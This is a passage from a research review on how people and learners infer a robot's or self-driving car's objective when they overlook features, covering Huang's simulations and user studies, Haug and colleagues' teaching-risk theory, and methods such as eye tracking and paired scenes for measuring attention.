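### Did the participants overlook acceleration?

Simulated observers that ignored acceleration learned best from the examples chosen for an observer who uses a cut-off and judges by distance on the road. Real participants had also done best with those examples. Huang suggests participants may have overlooked acceleration too, because they were watching a video. In a realistic driving simulator with force feedback, they would have noticed it much more.

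This is plausible, since people watching a video can't feel the car brake, but the resemblance is weak evidence for it. Examples based on distance on the road also taught the widest range of simulated observers who knew all five features, so they should work well on people whether or not those people overlooked anything. The result for people is also uncertain, because the distance measures differed only marginally in how well they taught them.

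Huang and colleagues did not vary which features participants attended to, and they don't report asking participants what they had considered. Researchers could test the effect of attention directly by telling half the participants that the car takes acceleration into account, or by putting half of them in a moving seat. Even if Huang and colleagues are right about people watching videos, passengers in a real car may behave differently because they can feel it brake.

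A further simulation in the thesis suggests a simpler reason why people might learn little. Huang made observers who knew all the right features twice as forgiving of trajectories that differ from a candidate's best one. The probability they gave to the true objective stayed close to zero whatever examples they saw. When Huang made them half as forgiving, they tended to learn well from the examples for approximate observers who judge by score or by distance on the road, but not from random scenes or the exact observer's single example. Nobody has measured how forgiving people are in this setting, so participants could have attended to the right features and still failed to learn the trade-offs.

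The coverage result suggests that people also predict from remembered examples, recalling what the car did in similar scenes and expecting it to do the same again. Huang models this by considering only examples of the same type as the new scene, such as merging. The modeled observer considers a trajectory likely if it follows the same strategy as one of those examples and lies close to it. She never expects a strategy she hasn't seen.

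Huang then combines memory and inference in a hybrid model. The model calculates a trajectory's probability under each and takes the smaller value, so it predicts that people will expect a trajectory only when both probabilities are high. Suppose a passenger has seen the car merge in front several times but never behind. In a new scene, merging behind might have a 40% probability based on inference about the car's objective but 0% based on memory, so the hybrid model predicts that she won't expect it.

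To compare the models, Huang correlated each one's predictions with the confidence ratings from the user studies, averaged within each group. The five models of inference alone had correlations of 0.34 to 0.40, and the model of memory alone had a correlation of 0.40. The hybrid's correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.61, depending on which model of inference it included. The best hybrid accounts for about 37% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 16% for the best model of inference alone.

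Huang concludes that people use both kinds of reasoning. The hybrid has an advantage in this comparison because the coverage result inspired it and Huang tested it on ratings from the same studies. It also relies on scene types and strategies that the researchers defined by hand. A test with new participants would be stronger.

People's need to see every one of the car's strategies is easier to explain by memory than by their overlooking acceleration. Inference could also explain part of it. Someone who has seen the car cut in but never hold back has no evidence of how much danger would make it hold back, so she may expect it to cut in everywhere.

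The thesis also mentions other explanations. People might first decide which strategy the car will follow and only then imagine a trajectory, or they might infer different objectives for different kinds of scene. In 2017, Huang and colleagues had suggested that people may infer an objective from a richer set of features than the car uses. In that case participants had extra features, whereas the thesis suggests that they lacked one. The scores do not show which explanation is right.

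### Later experiments with people

No known later experiment has deliberately given people the wrong features and measured what they inferred about a robot. The closest is in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), where 100 participants watched replays of someone walking through small mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. Some routes led through notches that the walker might not have known were passable. A walker who preferred pink but didn't know this would go to yellow whenever pink was behind a notch. For each route, participants judged whether the walker knew the notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink.

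This resembles a passenger's problem, because the observer has to infer a preference without knowing which features of the world influenced the choice. But the participants knew about the notches and had to allow for the possibility that the walker didn't, whereas a passenger who overlooks braking doesn't know that her explanation is missing something. Being good at the first task would not necessarily help with the second.

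Other studies of how people learn a robot's objective have varied the teaching. In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that introducing features gradually had no effect on what people learned. Choosing demonstrations by modelling what the learner already believed improved people's results on difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones. In 2024, Lee and colleagues varied the tests and feedback that accompanied the demonstrations. In most recent work on overlooked features, the robot does the inferring. In a user study by Merker and colleagues, people taught a real robot arm with demonstrations that left some features unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* deals with the same problem when a robot asks people which of several behaviours they prefer.

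## Teaching risk: a bound on the harm from unseen features

Huang's simulations counted how often a missing feature stops an observer from finding the right weights, but not how much harm the resulting mistake does. Haug and colleagues had studied that harm a year earlier, in 2018. In their setup, a learner watches a teacher and then does the task. They score the learner by the true objective, although the learner sees only some of the objective's features or combinations of them. They call this worldview mismatch. In their main example, a human driver teaches a self-driving car that has only cameras and distance sensors, but a robot can also teach a person.

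### What the learner cannot see

The theory compares policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. The feature expectations of a policy π are the average totals of each feature that it produces, with later steps counting for less:

μ(π) = average of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the situations the robot passes through, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Because the objective is a weighted sum, the policy's expected reward is θ·μ(π).

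The learner receives Aφ in place of φ, where the matrix A is her worldview, so she sees Aμ(π) instead of μ(π). Haug and colleagues assume that she can match the teacher's Aμ(π), for example with Abbeel and Ng's method. Her μ(π) may still differ from the teacher's by any vector v in the kernel of A, the set of all v for which Av = 0. If a passenger attends to closeness and delay but overlooks braking, the kernel consists of all changes in braking alone.

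Teaching risk, written ρ, is the largest value of θ·v for any v in the kernel with length at most 1. θ's projection onto the kernel is the part of the true weights that lies in directions she can't see, and ρ equals its length. Since θ has length 1, ρ is between 0 and 1. The table gives some examples for the car.

| Ratio of weights (closeness : delay : braking) | What the learner sees | ρ |
|---|---|---|
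| 1 : 1 : 1 | Closeness and delay | 0.58 |
| 1 : 1 : 0.1 | Closeness and delay | 0.07 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | Closeness only | 0.82 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | Closeness, and the sum of delay and braking | 0 |
| 1 : 1 : 3 | Closeness, and the sum of delay and braking | 0.43 |

In the first row, normalizing the weight vector to length 1 makes each weight 1/√3. The kernel is the braking axis, so ρ = 1/√3. The fourth row shows that teaching risk is not simply a count of missing features. That learner can't tell delay from braking, but she loses nothing because the car's reward gives them equal weight.

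The value of ρ also depends on the units used for each feature. If an engineer measured braking in a unit ten times as large, its values would shrink to a tenth and its weight would grow tenfold. In the first row, ρ would rise from 0.58 to 0.99, although nothing about the car or the learner had changed. A value of ρ therefore means little unless we know how much each feature can vary.

### When the best behaviour is a poor lesson

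Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 per step. The robot starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. Each cell is its own feature, and the learner sees only whether the robot is in the middle one. Since the middle cell is worth nothing, the whole objective lies in the kernel and the teaching risk ρ is 1.

The best policy heads right and then alternates between the last two cells, where its reward averages 0.75 per step. Its mirror image heads left, alternates between the first two cells and averages −0.75. Both cross the middle equally often, so a learner who watches the best policy may adopt the mirror image and believe she has copied the best policy perfectly.

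The teacher could instead show a modest policy that goes to the middle and then alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, which earns an average of 0.25. Among policies that don't randomise, the only other one that looks the same to the learner alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left, which earns an average of −0.25. The learner's worst possible result is now much less bad.

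This advantage exists only in the worst case. If she picked at random between the two matching policies, her expected reward would be zero after either lesson, because the row is symmetrical. The modest lesson is the right choice for a teacher who wants to limit the damage and doesn't know which matching policy the learner will pick.

### How much the learner can lose

Theorem 1 bounds the gap between the teacher's reward and the learner's, both measured by the true objective. If her feature expectations match the teacher's to within ε in her own view, then

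gap < ε/σ(A) + ρ × diam.

Here diam is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which her worldview scales anything that it doesn't hide completely. For instance, if she registers delay at a tenth of its strength, σ(A) is at most 0.1, and a mismatch that looks like 0.01 to her can be a real difference of 0.1.

The proof divides the difference between the two policies into a part she can see and a part in the kernel, which she can't. The visible part can't be longer than ε/σ(A), or she would have noticed a mismatch larger than ε. Because θ has length 1, that part changes the reward by no more than its own length. The hidden part can't be longer than diam, and each unit of it changes the reward by at most ρ. Adding the two maximum changes in reward gives the bound.

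The second term often overestimates the possible loss. Suppose the three features have equal weights, each total can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the learner overlooks braking but matches the other two perfectly. The diameter is √3, so the bound allows a gap of 1. But she can lose at most 0.58, by braking as much as possible where the teacher doesn't brake at all. The bound is larger because the diameter includes differences in closeness and delay, which she has already matched.

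### Whether optimal behaviour looks optimal to her

Unlike a learner who copies the robot, a passenger who watches it has to make sense of what she sees. According to Proposition 1, if ρ is above zero, truly optimal behaviour looks suboptimal to the learner whatever weights she puts on the features she sees, unless all the weights are zero, in which case every behaviour is optimal. Taken at face value, this would mean that any missing feature with a non-zero weight eventually leaves an exact observer with no candidate weights.

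The proposition assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, which Haug and colleagues call a technical assumption. On a smooth boundary, each optimal point is optimal for only one direction of θ. If part of θ is hidden from the learner, moving from the robot's optimum in a hidden direction can lead to a point inside the set. That point looks the same to her as the optimum, but for any weights she might use, some achievable policy does better, so the robot seems to her to have missed an improvement.

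But their own model has a finite number of states and actions, so the boundary is not smooth. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes the result that the discounted frequencies with which policies take each action in each state form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. The corners come from policies that don't randomise. Feature expectations are weighted sums of these frequencies, so they form a polytope too. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) describes the same shape for tasks with a fixed number of steps. A corner can remain optimal when the reward weights change, sometimes even when they change enough to give the hidden feature no weight.

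A robot vacuum, for example, might give cleanliness a weight of 0.8 and quietness a weight of 0.6, with both features measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Its owner ignores noise, so ρ is 0.6. If the two goals conflict and the achievable combinations form a disc of radius 1, the vacuum does best at 0.8 for cleanliness and 0.6 for quietness. The owner knows it could have reached 1 for cleanliness, so it seems to her to be doing a poor job. If the vacuum can instead choose its route and motor speed separately, and each affects only one of the two features, the achievable combinations form a square. The vacuum then reaches 1 on both features, and its behaviour looks perfect to her even though ρ is still 0.6.

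So Proposition 1 can fail in a finite problem, and in half of Huang's teaching scenes, dropping a feature also left the car's best trajectory unchanged. But it doesn't always fail. In the five-cell row, the best policy crosses the middle whenever it starts on the left. The robot should have stayed near the middle if that cell were good, and stayed on the left if it were bad, so no nonzero weight on the middle cell explains what the robot does. Whether a missing feature shows in the robot's behavior therefore depends on the shape of the problem as well as on ρ.

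Theorem 2 is more robust, because its proof doesn't use the smooth boundary. It guarantees that for some weights on the features the learner sees, truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best by at most

diam × ‖A‖ × ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which her worldview stretches anything. This limit shrinks to zero as ρ does. If A merely deletes features, the weights that the proof constructs are the true trade-offs among the features that remain. An approximate observer who judges by score, and whose tolerance is above the limit, will therefore never discard the true trade-offs.

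The guarantee is loose, however. In the earlier scene, the car merges in front to avoid hard braking, which the passenger overlooks. With her weights scaled to length 1, the car's choice looks 0.71 worse to her than merging behind, so a tolerance of 0.71 is enough to keep the true ratio. The theorem only guarantees this for tolerances of at least 2.65.

### Choosing which feature to teach

If demonstrations alone can't guarantee good performance, the teacher can also change the learner's worldview. Haug and colleagues represent teaching a feature as adding a row to A. This might mean installing a sensor on a machine or making a person aware of something she had not considered. A teacher who could convey any feature would teach the objective itself as a single feature, which would bring ρ to zero. They rule this out by giving the teacher a fixed list of teachable features, because sensors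 cost money and people can only use features that are simple combinations of things they can observe.

In each round of the TRGREEDY algorithm, the teacher calculates what the teaching risk ρ would be after teaching each feature on the list, then teaches the one that lowers it most. The learner updates her worldview and tries again to match the teacher's demonstrations.

Suppose the weights on closeness, delay and braking are in the ratio 2:2:1, and the learner sees only closeness. Her teaching risk is 0.75. Learning about delay would lower it to 0.33 and learning about braking only to 0.67, so the teacher starts with delay. When the teachable features are the objective's own features, as here, the rule is to teach the most heavily weighted feature that she doesn't yet see. The rule doesn't account for how much that feature varies, so the first lesson could be about delay even if the delay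 is the same whatever the car does.

Haug and colleagues first tested whether ρ predicts performance. They used a 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 blocks, with one feature per block and random weights. For each n from 1 to 100, they created five learners that each observed n random combinations of the features. Learners with a lower ρ performed more consistently. But many with a fairly high ρ also performed well, so the researchers concluded that the bound in Theorem 1 is too conservative in general.

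High values of ρ are common under this design. A random worldview with n blends hides, on average, a share 1 − n/100 of the squared length of θ, so a learner who receives 75 blends still has a ρ of about 0.5. Learners needed to see less when discounting was weak, because later rewards then counted for nearly as much as early ones and a learner could do well by finding any good block, however distant.

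In a smaller grid with 25 blocks, the researchers placed a few large rewards and a few obstacles, and gave the other blocks almost no reward. Over 100 runs, the first feature TRGREEDY taught was usually the location of a large reward or an obstacle, which was the information the learner most needed.

The main comparison used the larger grid and 70 random teachable features, again over 100 runs. TRGREEDY did significantly better than teaching features in random order. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature in turn and taught the one that gave the best result. But that method was far slower and required the teacher to know how the learner learns, while TRGREEDY requires only the true weights and the kernel of A.

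All these learners were programs that learned each new feature perfectly. Beating a random order is also easy when a few features have much of the weight, though the near tie with the simulation method suggests that ρ captures most of what matters in these grids.

### When the learner is a person

A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) asked whether anyone could calculate teaching risk in practice, since it requires the true weights and people usually use IRL because they don't know those weights. This objection doesn't apply when a robot explains itself, because the robot has access to its own weights. The hard part is then finding A, because the robot can't directly observe which features a passenger attends to. Without A, it can't calculate the kernel, ρ or the next feature to teach.

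Teaching a person a new feature is also harder than adding a row to a matrix, which gives the learner an exact measurement of that feature in every state from then on. A person who hears that braking matters still has to estimate it, and experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help people do this.

The theorems also concern performing a task, whereas a passenger needs to predict what the car will do. Theorem 1 limits how much reward a learner loses when she does the task herself, in the same environment where she watched the teacher. That loss can be small even when a passenger's prediction is wrong, because two different manoeuvres can score nearly the same. With the weights of Huang's simulated car, for example, ρ is below 0.002 if the passenger overlooks acceleration, yet leaving acceleration out often changed the car's best trajectory. ρ is this low partly because the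 car's closeness feature is on a different scale from the rest. Conversely, the vacuum's owner can predict its route perfectly even though ρ is 0.6.

### Objectives that are not weighted sums

Another NIPS reviewer criticised the work for covering only the linear case. The linear form of the objective matters less here than the assumption that the learner's features are linear functions of the true ones, which rules out cases like the stretched distance penalty. Haug and colleagues planned to study nonlinear settings, but no later work appears to have extended their theorems to them.

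*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a related nonlinear problem. A person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the robot can always lower those attributes a little further to improve the ones in its objective.

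They also identify when the person's loss from this becomes arbitrarily large. Roughly, this happens when taking any attribute to an extreme eventually lowers her total utility and the unmentioned attributes can fall far enough. In one of their examples, a recommendation system optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility rises at first, then falls below where it started. Theorem 1 avoids such unlimited losses because discounting and a finite number of states keep diam finite, but a small ρ offers no protection where feature totals can grow without limit.

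### Learners whose worldview the teacher does not know

Several later papers relax the assumption that the teacher knows the learner. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, a follow-up from the same group, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave learners preferences of their own, which could stem from a mismatched worldview. In a grid where stars are worth 1 and plus signs 0.9, some learners avoid coloured cells near the stars, although the true objective ignores those cells. These learners therefore attend to extra features, to which they have a fixed aversion. When the teacher ignored the aversion and showed the optimal route to a star, a learner who would not go near it earned an average of 0.01. A teacher who allowed for the aversion taught her to earn 7.20. Learners with no aversions earned about 8 with either teacher.

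Unlike Huang's simulated observers, these learners can't conclude that the extra feature has no weight. As in the five-cell row, they learned more from a suboptimal demonstration than from the optimal one.

Tschiatschek and colleagues also considered a teacher who doesn't know the learner's constraints. After each demonstration, the teacher observes what the learner does and narrows down what the learner will accept. One version is guaranteed to end within a chosen margin of the best result the constraints allow, and in simulations its results soon came close to those of a teacher who knew the constraints from the start. But the teacher has to observe the learner's exact feature expectations. The learner in this setting also sees every feature in the true objective, so the method identifies the learner's constraints but doesn't detect features the learner can't see.

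Other teachers test the learner. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the teacher periodically asks the learner to perform the task, estimates her current policy from the results, and demonstrates where it differs most from the teacher's own. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023), the teacher infers the learner's current objective by applying IRL to her attempts. Both methods estimate what she has learned so far, but if she keeps failing the same test, the teacher can't tell whether she has a weight wrong or is missing a feature.

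A robot with several passengers may not find one lesson that suits them all. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) shows that when a demonstration leaves out just one state, two learners can infer different policies from it, even though the teacher knows every learner's model perfectly. The learners in the paper differ mainly in how reliably their actions work, but according to a footnote, the analysis extends with minor changes to learners with different features.

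The closest work on an unknown worldview reverses the roles, with an AI system inferring what a person wants from her ratings of its behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses a kernel much like the one in teaching risk to describe the remaining uncertainty. In its example, a person rates blocks of code but never notices a security vulnerability in any of them. Her ratings then fit any weight on vulnerabilities, including one that rewards them. Adding a block whose vulnerability she does notice determines the weight, even if she still misses the other vulnerability, provided the system knows which features she believes each block has.

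Lang and Forré then drop the requirement to know her features exactly. The system can instead use a richer set of features that can reproduce hers, and her beliefs about them, through weighted sums. If her ratings leave no uncertainty within that richer set, the system can infer her objective without identifying which features she uses. However, a richer set leaves at least as much uncertainty as the true one, so it may take more ratings to remove. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large AI models, but the proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it on people.

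## Which features people attend to, and how to find out

Huang's simulations and the theorems of Haug and colleagues both take as given which features the observer attends to. Most experiments on what people leave out come from psychology and economics, and they use mazes and medicine labels more often than robots.

### Why people overlook some features and add others

Observers can't perceive some features. People watching a video, like Huang's participants, can't feel a car brake. The camera's position also limits what they can see. A camera directly above a robot arm shows how far to the side of a laptop the arm carries a cup, but not how high. Telling a viewer to consider height wouldn't help, because she would need a second camera to see it.

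People may also overlook visible features when there are too many to keep in mind. Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, tracked the eyes of 32 people at an Australian university as they chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary one and neither. Each person made eight choices, with three to eight attributes on display, such as price or who recommended the product. The number of attributes displayed was the strongest predictor of how many attributes people never looked at, ahead of time pressure and personal characteristics. This is weaker evidence of overload than it seems, because the number skipped would rise even if people always skipped the same share, such as one attribute out of four and two out of eight. Most participants' attention also varied from one choice to the next, so a list of the features someone attends to in one scene may not hold in another.

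People also simplify a task when they plan. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) propose that people choose a mental model by weighing how well the resulting plan would work against how many things they have to represent. They tested this with mazes. Their model subtracts one point for each step and one for each obstacle kept in mind, so an obstacle is worth representing only if ignoring it would add more than about one step.

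In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model kept. The model also predicted which obstacles 78 other participants could recall, in mazes where some important obstacles lay far from the best route. Ho and colleagues gave the same memory questions to people who had only looked at the mazes and to people who had followed a marked route without planning. Those two groups' answers did not fully explain the pattern among people who had planned, which suggests that planning itself affects what people represent.

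The people in the mazes were planning their own moves, so passengers may likewise simplify traffic around their own plans rather than the car's decisions. A passenger who wants to arrive on time may not need to consider how harshly the car turns, even when that determines what the car does. If passengers did simplify traffic around the car's decisions, feature mismatch would do little harm, because they would keep whatever changes the car's best option.

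People don't simplify perfectly, either. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the maze data and reported a new experiment. The more aware people were of an obstacle's two nearest neighbours, the more aware they were of the obstacle itself, even after accounting for how useful it was. Attention therefore spilled over from relevant obstacles to irrelevant ones nearby. The size of this effect varied considerably between people. People's awareness matched the model best when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the screen. Similarly, a passenger might mention a lorry in her explanation because it is next to the gap she is watching, although nobody has tested this.

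Choosing the best simplification in advance would require considering everything first, which would defeat the purpose of simplifying. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people build the simplified model as they go. The paper's model makes useful predictions while representing only a few of the objects, and it matched people's behaviour better than alternatives in a planning task and a physical reasoning task. If passengers reason this way, one who never imagines the manoeuvre the car rejected may never have a reason to think about braking.

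Finally, people expect certain machines to care about certain things. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people while they watched a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. This is close to right, because falling into a hole ends the attempt, so a successful agent has to avoid holes anyway. But the reward does not favor a route that stays far from the holes over one that passes closer and is just as reliable.

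In a second study, 34 people watched two simulated service robots learn. One cleaned a room without breaking vases, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table towards a patient. Hilpert and colleagues told participants how the rewards worked. Some still said that the second robot aimed to deliver the medicine safely, or to improve the force of its pushes, although its reward included only the distance to the target and a bonus for delivery. The story about a patient and the wording of the question, which was about the robot's goals, may have encouraged such answers. Participants did not have to predict the robot's behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether they would have relied on these extra features.

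### When people imitate instead of inferring a goal

Two people who attend to the same features can still reason from them differently. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) compares two simulated observers. One uses IRL to infer an agent's objective, then uses that objective to predict what the agent would do in a new situation. The other uses imitation learning, predicting the agent's action from what it did in similar situations without inferring an objective. For each observer, an algorithm chose a summary, a small set of situations and actions from which that observer should learn the most.

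In the first of three tasks, an agent moved around a 9-by-9 grid of tiles in five colours, worth between −100 and 100. The second task was a small game of Pac-Man with one ghost. In the third, a simulator of HIV treatment, the agent read six blood measurements and decided whether to give each of two drugs. The observers then predicted what the agent would do in situations the summary had left out.

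Each observer usually predicted best from the summary chosen for its own way of reasoning. The main exception was Pac-Man, where the IRL observer did about as well with either summary. With suitable summaries, IRL was more accurate in the grid and imitation in the other two tasks.

According to an appendix, Lage and colleagues gave the two observers different features in the grid and Pac-Man tasks. In the grid, for example, the imitating observer also saw the colours of neighbouring tiles. A mismatch in those tasks was therefore partly a mismatch of features. The HIV task is a cleaner test because both observers used the same six measurements. The wrong summary still made their predictions less accurate.

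Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one summary from either the HIV task or the grid, predicted nine of the agent's actions, and explained in writing how they had decided.

| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 | 75 |
| Accuracy expected from guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Accuracy with the summary chosen for imitation | 45% | 38% |
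| Accuracy with the summary chosen for IRL | 33% | 37% |
| Participants who described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| Participants who described IRL | One person | 27% |

In the HIV task, where most people compared the new patient with similar ones, the summary chosen for imitation worked significantly better (p < 0.001). In the grid, the choice of summary made no significant difference (p = 0.24), but how people reasoned mattered. The 20 people who described IRL got 66% of the actions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation.

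Participants chose their own way of reasoning, so the more careful ones may have been both more likely to work out the goal and better at predicting. The two tasks also differ in several ways. It is obvious what moving across a grid does, but not how an unnamed drug changes six blood measurements, and nobody can plan as the agent does without knowing the drug's effect. Lage and colleagues had expected this difficulty to discourage people from using IRL.

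The study shows that how people reason depends on the task, but it does not show which features they reason about, because the researchers neither varied nor measured the features. The written answers offer some hints. Lage and colleagues told participants that the agent in the grid navigated only by tile colour, but some explained its behaviour by position, such as a wish to reach the centre of the screen. One participant correctly decided that the agent was heading for blue tiles, then also wondered whether it preferred to go left, right or towards the centre.

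In the HIV task, the screen showed the blood measurements as a row of bars. Some participants compared the heights of the bars, while others compared the overall shape of the chart. Reordering the bars would change the shape without changing anything about the patient, so the second group was using a feature that came from the display and that the agent didn't have.

### Inattention, indifference and inability

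Suppose a passenger's predictions are the same however hard the car would have to brake. The remedy depends on why. If she isn't paying attention to braking, mentioning it may be enough. If she has thought about it and decided that the car gives it no weight, she needs evidence that braking counts. If she can't judge from her seat or screen how hard the car brakes, she needs a better view.

Few studies directly measure what observers think about. Hilpert and colleagues note that researchers have mostly worked out people's inferences about robots from how people interact with the robots. In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein choose demonstrations for a modelled user who knows everything about the task except the reward. They leave tests with people to future work. The 2026 user study by Merker and colleagues scored the demonstrations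 that people gave a robot arm, but not the features those people had in mind.

### Asking people

The simplest method is to ask an observer what she thinks the robot cares about. An open question doesn't suggest any features to her, but she may leave out something she used without putting it into words. In Lage and colleagues' grid task, more than half of the explanations were too vague to reveal even how the person had reasoned. The format also affects how much people say. In Hilpert and colleagues' interviews, people who watched six short clips made about three times as many statements as people who watched two long videos.

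A researcher can instead list the features and ask which ones the observer ignored. *Mode and Frame Matter* reports a survey in which people chose between options with several attributes. Internet panel members were more likely to say that they had considered every attribute than people who answered by post or in a personal interview. The researchers had reasoned that personal interviews should get the fullest attention, because interviewers are trained to keep people engaged. The groups came from different samples, so it is unclear whether the panel members paid more attention or were only more willing to say so. A list also draws attention to features the person had overlooked, so it should come after any open question.

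Asking people which feature decided a particular prediction ties their answer to a scene, but it reveals only the feature that made the difference there. If both manoeuvres would take equally long, a passenger who weighs closeness and delay will correctly answer that closeness decided her prediction, even though she also considers delay. Lage and colleagues asked for explanations only once, at the end, so they could not match an answer to a prediction. Asking after every scene would solve this, but people might start looking for features to mention.

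A memory test relies less on self-report. After some mazes, Ho and colleagues showed participants two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. A researcher could also show a clip of a car and then ask how hard it braked. A participant who remembers correctly was able to perceive the braking, but she may not have used it to explain anything. One who answers incorrectly may have been unable to perceive it, not attended to it, or forgotten it.

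### Pairs of scenes that differ in one feature

A person's predictions can reveal a feature that she uses without naming it. Suppose merging in front has a closeness of 2, and merging behind has a delay of 1 and no braking. A passenger who gives closeness and delay equal weight expects the car to merge behind. The researcher then changes the scene so that merging behind also requires 3 units of braking. If she gives braking the same weight as the other two features, merging behind now has a total penalty of 4, and she expects the car to merge in front. If she overlooks braking, her prediction stays the same.

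She also doesn't switch if she gives braking a weight of only 0.2, because merging behind then has a cost of 1.6, still less than 2. One pair of scenes can therefore miss a feature that she takes into account. The researcher should try several amounts of braking, because with 6 units the cost would be 2.2 and she would switch.

A passenger who never switches may not be paying attention to the braking, may think it has no weight in the car's choices, or may be unable to judge it. To test whether she can judge it, the researcher can show her two clips and ask in which one the car brakes harder. If she can tell, the researcher can mention braking, without revealing whether it counts, and repeat the scenes. A change in her predictions would suggest that she had not been thinking about braking, and no change would suggest that she believes it has no weight. However, she may take the mention as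 a hint that braking counts. To measure how much a hint alone changes predictions, the researcher can mention an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the other car, to other participants.

Pairs of scenes that differ in only one feature are hard to find in real traffic, where harder braking usually goes with more delay, but a simulator can vary each one separately. Huang's test scenes differed in many features at once, so we can't tell from people's answers what effect any one feature had.

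### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records where people look without interrupting them. *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions* explains that the method assumes people attend to what their eyes rest on, and reports that a person typically needs 200 to 600 milliseconds to see an object. Spinks and Mortimer counted an attribute as ignored if a participant's eyes never rested on it.

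Where people look does not always show what they attend to. The review *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* notes that people sometimes look straight at an object without noticing it because they are concentrating on something else. They can also attend to something without looking at it. In their new maze experiment, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues asked participants to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen while planning, and monitored whether they did. Participants were still more aware of some obstacles than others, so a record of their gaze would not have shown which ones they were attending to.

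Eye tracking is also harder to interpret in driving. The price on a medicine label is printed in one place, so eye tracking can show when someone looks at it. Braking and delay have no such place on the screen, and a passenger who looks at the lorry ahead might be attending to its distance, its speed or the fact that it is a lorry. Eye tracking can therefore help identify which objects she looks at, but not which of their features she uses or whether she thinks a feature affects the car's decisions.

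Ho and colleagues also tried a substitute for eye tracking, in which participants saw an obstacle only while they held the mouse over it. This clearly records what someone chose to inspect, and their model predicted those choices well. But moving a mouse to something takes more effort than glancing at it, so people may inspect less than they would normally notice.

### Fitting observer models

A researcher can also build one observer model for each possible set of attended features and check which best matches a person's predictions. Five features give 31 non-empty sets. The comparison works only if the sets lead to different predictions. For example, if braking is always proportional to delay, adding braking to a set that already includes delay doesn't change the predictions.

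Even ideal scenes can't distinguish inattention from indifference if a person's beliefs stay fixed, because leaving braking out of her model has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. But the two can be distinguished by how she learns. Suppose a passenger knows that closeness and delay each have a weight of 1, and thinks there is a 90% chance that braking has a weight of 0 and a 10% chance that it has a weight of 1. She then watches the car merge in front at a closeness of 2, when merging behind would have meant 1 unit of delay and 3 of braking. If she expects the car to choose each option with probability proportional to e^(−cost), where cost is the weighted sum of the features, three such lane changes raise her belief that braking counts from 10% to about 80%. A passenger who overlooks braking, and is less sure of the other weights, will conclude from the same lane changes that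 delay matters more than she thought. The two passengers will then make different predictions about scenes without braking, where the second will overestimate how likely the car is to merge in front.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, apply models of attention to the related problem of inferring what a driver ignores from how she drives. Their simulated drivers consider only some of the objects on the road when planning, and each has biases towards noticing or ignoring ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 drives by each of 1,000 drivers, the method recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but not the bias about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers tended to pay attention to them whatever their bias.

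They also fitted a standard IRL model to a driver who tended to overlook ice. This model assumes that the driver notices everything, so under it, driving on ice can only reflect a liking for ice or random error. The original driver had used two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted driver used the first, largely avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Inattention can therefore produce behavior that no preference in the model reproduces. However, Banerjee and colleagues knew the true reward and tested their method only on simulated drivers. In realistic traffic, it needed at least 12 minutes of driving from each driver.

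Fitting can also make a way of reasoning look like a missing feature. A passenger who expects the car to repeat what it did in the most similar clip may seem to ignore braking, because she isn't weighing features against each other. A fair comparison of feature sets would therefore need to allow for memory, as Huang's hybrid model does. It would also need more data from each person, since Huang's study had only 24 ratings per participant to choose among 31 feature sets and estimate the weights. Pooling everyone's ratings would help, but it would show what the group tended to attend to rather than what any one passenger had missed.

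## When people teach the robot and overlook a feature

A person who teaches a robot can overlook a feature, just as a passenger can. The robot infers her objective from what she does, such as moving its arm through a task, pushing the arm when it goes wrong, or choosing between two trajectories. If she isn't thinking about a feature at the time, her teaching won't reflect how much she cares about it, and the robot may learn to ignore it.

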